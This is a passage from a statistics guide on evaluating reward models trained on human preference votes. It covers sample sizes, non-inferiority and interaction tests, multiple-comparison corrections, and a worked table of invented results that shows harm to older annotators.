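Retraining with new seeds doesn't show how the results would change with different annotators in the training data. Retraining each arm on resampled prompts and annotators would show this directly, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) instead derive a formula for the uncertainty. They assume that everyone shares one reward but that some people follow it more reliably than others, and they estimate the reward and each person's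 reliability together. Allowing for differences in reliability widens the interval around each reward. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time.

Their method can identify pairs on which a reward model's ranking is little better than a guess. But it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the training votes are independent, and the votes aren't independent when the same annotator casts several of them. The test for a difference between two responses also treats the errors in their rewards as independent because different language models wrote the responses. The same reward model scores both responses, so the errors are related, and the variance should be calculated from the difference between the responses' features.

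### How many pairs a test needs

If a test has one label per pair, each pair contributes +1 to the accuracy gap when only the alternative is right, −1 when only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. When the arms differ in correctness on a share q of pairs and the true gap is δ, the variance of these values is q − δ². Applying Miller's sample-size formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

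The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With q = 0.15 and δ = 0.015, n = 7.85 × 0.1498 / 0.000225, or about 5,200 pairs. Turning the formula round gives the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect:

| Share of pairs where only one arm is right | 500 pairs | 2,400 pairs | 5,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
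| 15% | 4.8 points | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 6.8 points | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |

In the 500-pair tests by Zhang and colleagues, majority labels outperformed separate votes by only 1.5 points on MultiPref and 0.5 points on HelpSteer2, far less than the 4.8 points in the table. These gaps are not directly comparable with the table's, because the tests used every annotator's label rather than one label per pair.

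With m votes on a pair that the arms rank differently, the pair's contribution is the average of m values of +1 or −1. If opinion on the pair is evenly split, the votes partly cancel and the variance falls to 1/m. If everyone agrees, all the votes are the same and the extra ones add nothing. For 500 pairs with four votes each, when the arms rank 15% of pairs differently, the smallest detectable gaps are:

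| Opinion on the pairs the arms rank differently | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| Evenly split | 2.4 points |
| 70 to 30, in either direction | 2.9 points |
| Unanimous | 4.8 points |

The published gaps are still too small to detect on any row. The 1.5-point gap could be statistically significant if the two models ranked fewer than about 12% of the pairs differently and opinion was evenly split on nearly all of those pairs. Even that calculation does not account for annotators who labelled more than one pair.

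The same formula works for log loss, with the variance of the paired differences in place of q − δ². With the standard deviation of 0.095 from earlier, the smallest gain detectable with 2,400 pairs is 0.0054. Including the variation between five seeds raises this minimum to 0.0076, and using 20 seeds would lower it to about 0.0060. If a pilot gave these figures, the example protocol would be too small to reliably detect a true gain of 0.005, and adding seeds alone wouldn't fix this.

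### Testing for no harm where people agree

A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough to show that an alternative does no harm, because a small enough test will almost never detect a significant difference, even if the alternative is much worse.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses the largest acceptable loss in advance, called the margin, and concludes that the alternative is acceptable only if the whole confidence interval lies above that loss. Here are four possible results for accuracy on agreed pairs, with a margin of 1 point:

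| Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | Any loss is smaller than the margin |
| −0.2 | −2.4 to +2.0 | Inconclusive |
| −0.6 | −0.9 to −0.3 | Slightly worse, but acceptable |
| −2.0 | −2.9 to −1.1 | Unacceptably worse |

The first two rows have the same estimate, and neither differs significantly from zero, but only the first is evidence of safety. In the third row, the alternative is significantly worse but still passes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses an equivalence test, which sets limits in both directions.

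Passing requires a large test. If the arms are truly equal and rank 6% of agreed pairs differently, the developer needs about 4,700 agreed pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin. Collecting more votes on each pair barely helps, because nearly all of them favour the same response. A test with 1,000 agreed pairs can reliably rule out only losses of more than about 2.2 points, so the developer must accept a wider margin or add pairs. Benchmarks with one correct answer per item can add pairs cheaply, but they cover a narrower range of prompts.

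### Testing for help on contested pairs

Many alternatives are supposed to help mainly where people disagree. If contested and agreed pairs are tested separately and only the gain on contested pairs is significant, this doesn't show that the gains differ.

For instance, log loss might improve by 0.010 on contested pairs and 0.004 on agreed pairs, with a standard error of 0.004 for each. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between them is 0.006 with a standard error of 0.0057, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The interaction test is a direct test of this difference, and in the mixed model it tests whether β₁ is zero. If half the pairs are contested, the difference has twice the standard error of the overall gain, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall gain takes four times as many pairs.

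The measure can also affect whether an alternative seems to help more on contested or agreed pairs. Accuracy against single votes gives less weight to contested pairs, so an alternative that corrects the rankings of as many contested pairs as agreed pairs will seem to help less on the contested ones. The plan should therefore name the measure for this test.

**Don't define contested pairs with the votes used for scoring.** Imagine a test in which opinion on every pair is exactly 70 to 30. A majority-trained arm predicts 85% for the popular response every time, and a soft-label arm correctly predicts 70%. The pairs don't differ in any way, but with five votes on each, about 17% will be unanimous by chance. These are the expected log losses:

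| Pairs | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | **0.61** |
| Unanimous | **0.19** | 0.37 |
| Split | 0.78 | **0.66** |

Sorting the pairs by their votes puts the votes that favour confident predictions into one group. This makes soft labels falsely appear to help where people disagree and to do serious harm where they agree.

Grouping pairs by features known before the vote, the remedy given for calibration curves, also works here. Another remedy is to classify each vote by how the other four people voted on the same pair. In this example, both groups would then have expected losses of 0.68 and 0.61. Classifying by four votes still puts some pairs in the wrong class, which makes a real interaction look smaller than it is.

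### Many arms, measures and groups

Comparing several arms raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing several measures does. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, four equally good models gave six pairwise comparisons, and at least one was significant 19% of the time. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but comparisons that share a model tend to produce false positives together. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced the rate to 4%. On the real data with six models, only three of the five significant differences remained significant after correction.

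Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. If the four comparisons planned in the example protocol had p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20, the thresholds would be 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two comparisons would pass, and the method would stop at the third. Bonferroni would accept only the first. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that carries out paired, clustered and corrected comparisons.

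If a developer tests 20 groups for significant harm, correcting for multiple comparisons makes harm harder to detect, which favours the new method. Requiring the new method to pass a non-inferiority test in every group avoids this problem. It needs no correction, because adding groups only makes the overall requirement harder to meet. However, a good method can fail by chance. With three independent groups and an 80% chance of passing in each, it would pass all three only about half the time.

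The smallest groups cause most of the downward bias in worst-group accuracy described earlier. If a reward model is 65% accurate for every group, and nine groups cast 1,000 votes each while the tenth casts 50, the tenth group will have the lowest measured accuracy about 37% of the time and the highest about as often.

The developer can remove this bias by finding the worst group in one half of the test data and measuring its accuracy in the other half. A mixed model can also pull noisy group estimates towards the average, using the shrinkage formula given for personalised models. For example, if the average change is zero and true changes vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2, an estimated loss of 6 points with a standard error of 4 shrinks to a loss of 1.2 points. The shrunken estimate is the better guess, but it could hide real harm to an unusual group, and only more votes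 from that group can show whether it does.

### Reading a results table

These invented results compare a consensus arm with an alternative, each with five seeds. The test has 2,400 pairs with five votes each, and both arms have fitted temperatures. "Agreed" and "contested" describe how the other four people voted on the same pair. The intervals account for variation across prompts, annotators and seeds. Under the plan, the alternative must reduce log loss by at least 0.005, and its accuracy may fall by no more than 1 point on agreed pairs and 2 points in any age group.

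| Measure | Consensus | Alternative | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, all votes | 0.632 | 0.624 | −0.008 | −0.013 to −0.003 |
| Change in log loss, contested | | | −0.012 | −0.019 to −0.005 |
| Change in log loss, agreed | | | −0.002 | −0.010 to +0.006 |
| Contested change minus agreed change | | | −0.010 | −0.021 to +0.001 |
| Accuracy, all votes | 64.8% | 64.8% | 0.0 | −1.0 to +1.0 |
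| Accuracy, agreed | 79.0% | 78.8% | −0.2 | −1.7 to +1.3 |
| Accuracy, under 35 (5,400 votes) | 65.0% | 65.8% | +0.8 | −0.5 to +2.1 |
| Accuracy, 35 to 59 (5,400 votes) | 65.2% | 65.4% | +0.2 | −1.1 to +1.5 |
| Accuracy, 60 and over (1,200 votes) | 62.1% | 57.6% | −4.5 | −7.4 to −1.6 |

Log loss, the main measure, fell by 0.008, which meets the target. The interval excludes zero, but the true gain could be as small as 0.003, so the developer can be confident that there is a gain but not that it is large enough to matter. Accuracy is equal, so the alternative is no better overall at ranking the two responses, but its probabilities are closer to people's votes, which lowers log loss. Both arms have fitted temperatures, so a general drop in confidence can't explain the gain.

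The gain is significant on contested pairs and not on agreed ones, but the interval for the difference between the two gains includes zero, so the developer can't yet say that the alternative helps more where people disagree. The alternative also hasn't passed the test for no harm, because a loss of up to 1.7 points on agreed pairs is still possible and the margin is 1 point.

The last row is decisive because accuracy fell by 4.5 points for people aged 60 and over, more than the plan's limit of 2. The loss does not show in the overall average because this group cast only a tenth of the votes, and small gains in the other two groups cancel it out exactly. The loss remains significant after Holm's correction for three groups (p = 0.002), so chance differences between groups are unlikely to explain it.

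The 1,200 votes probably came from only about ten people, and two or three with unusual tastes could have caused much of the fall. The developer should keep the consensus arm for now and ask 50 more people in this age group to judge the same test pairs. At 120 votes each, this would cost $3,000 and require no new training. If the fall nearly disappears, the alternative would be worth testing again with more agreed pairs.
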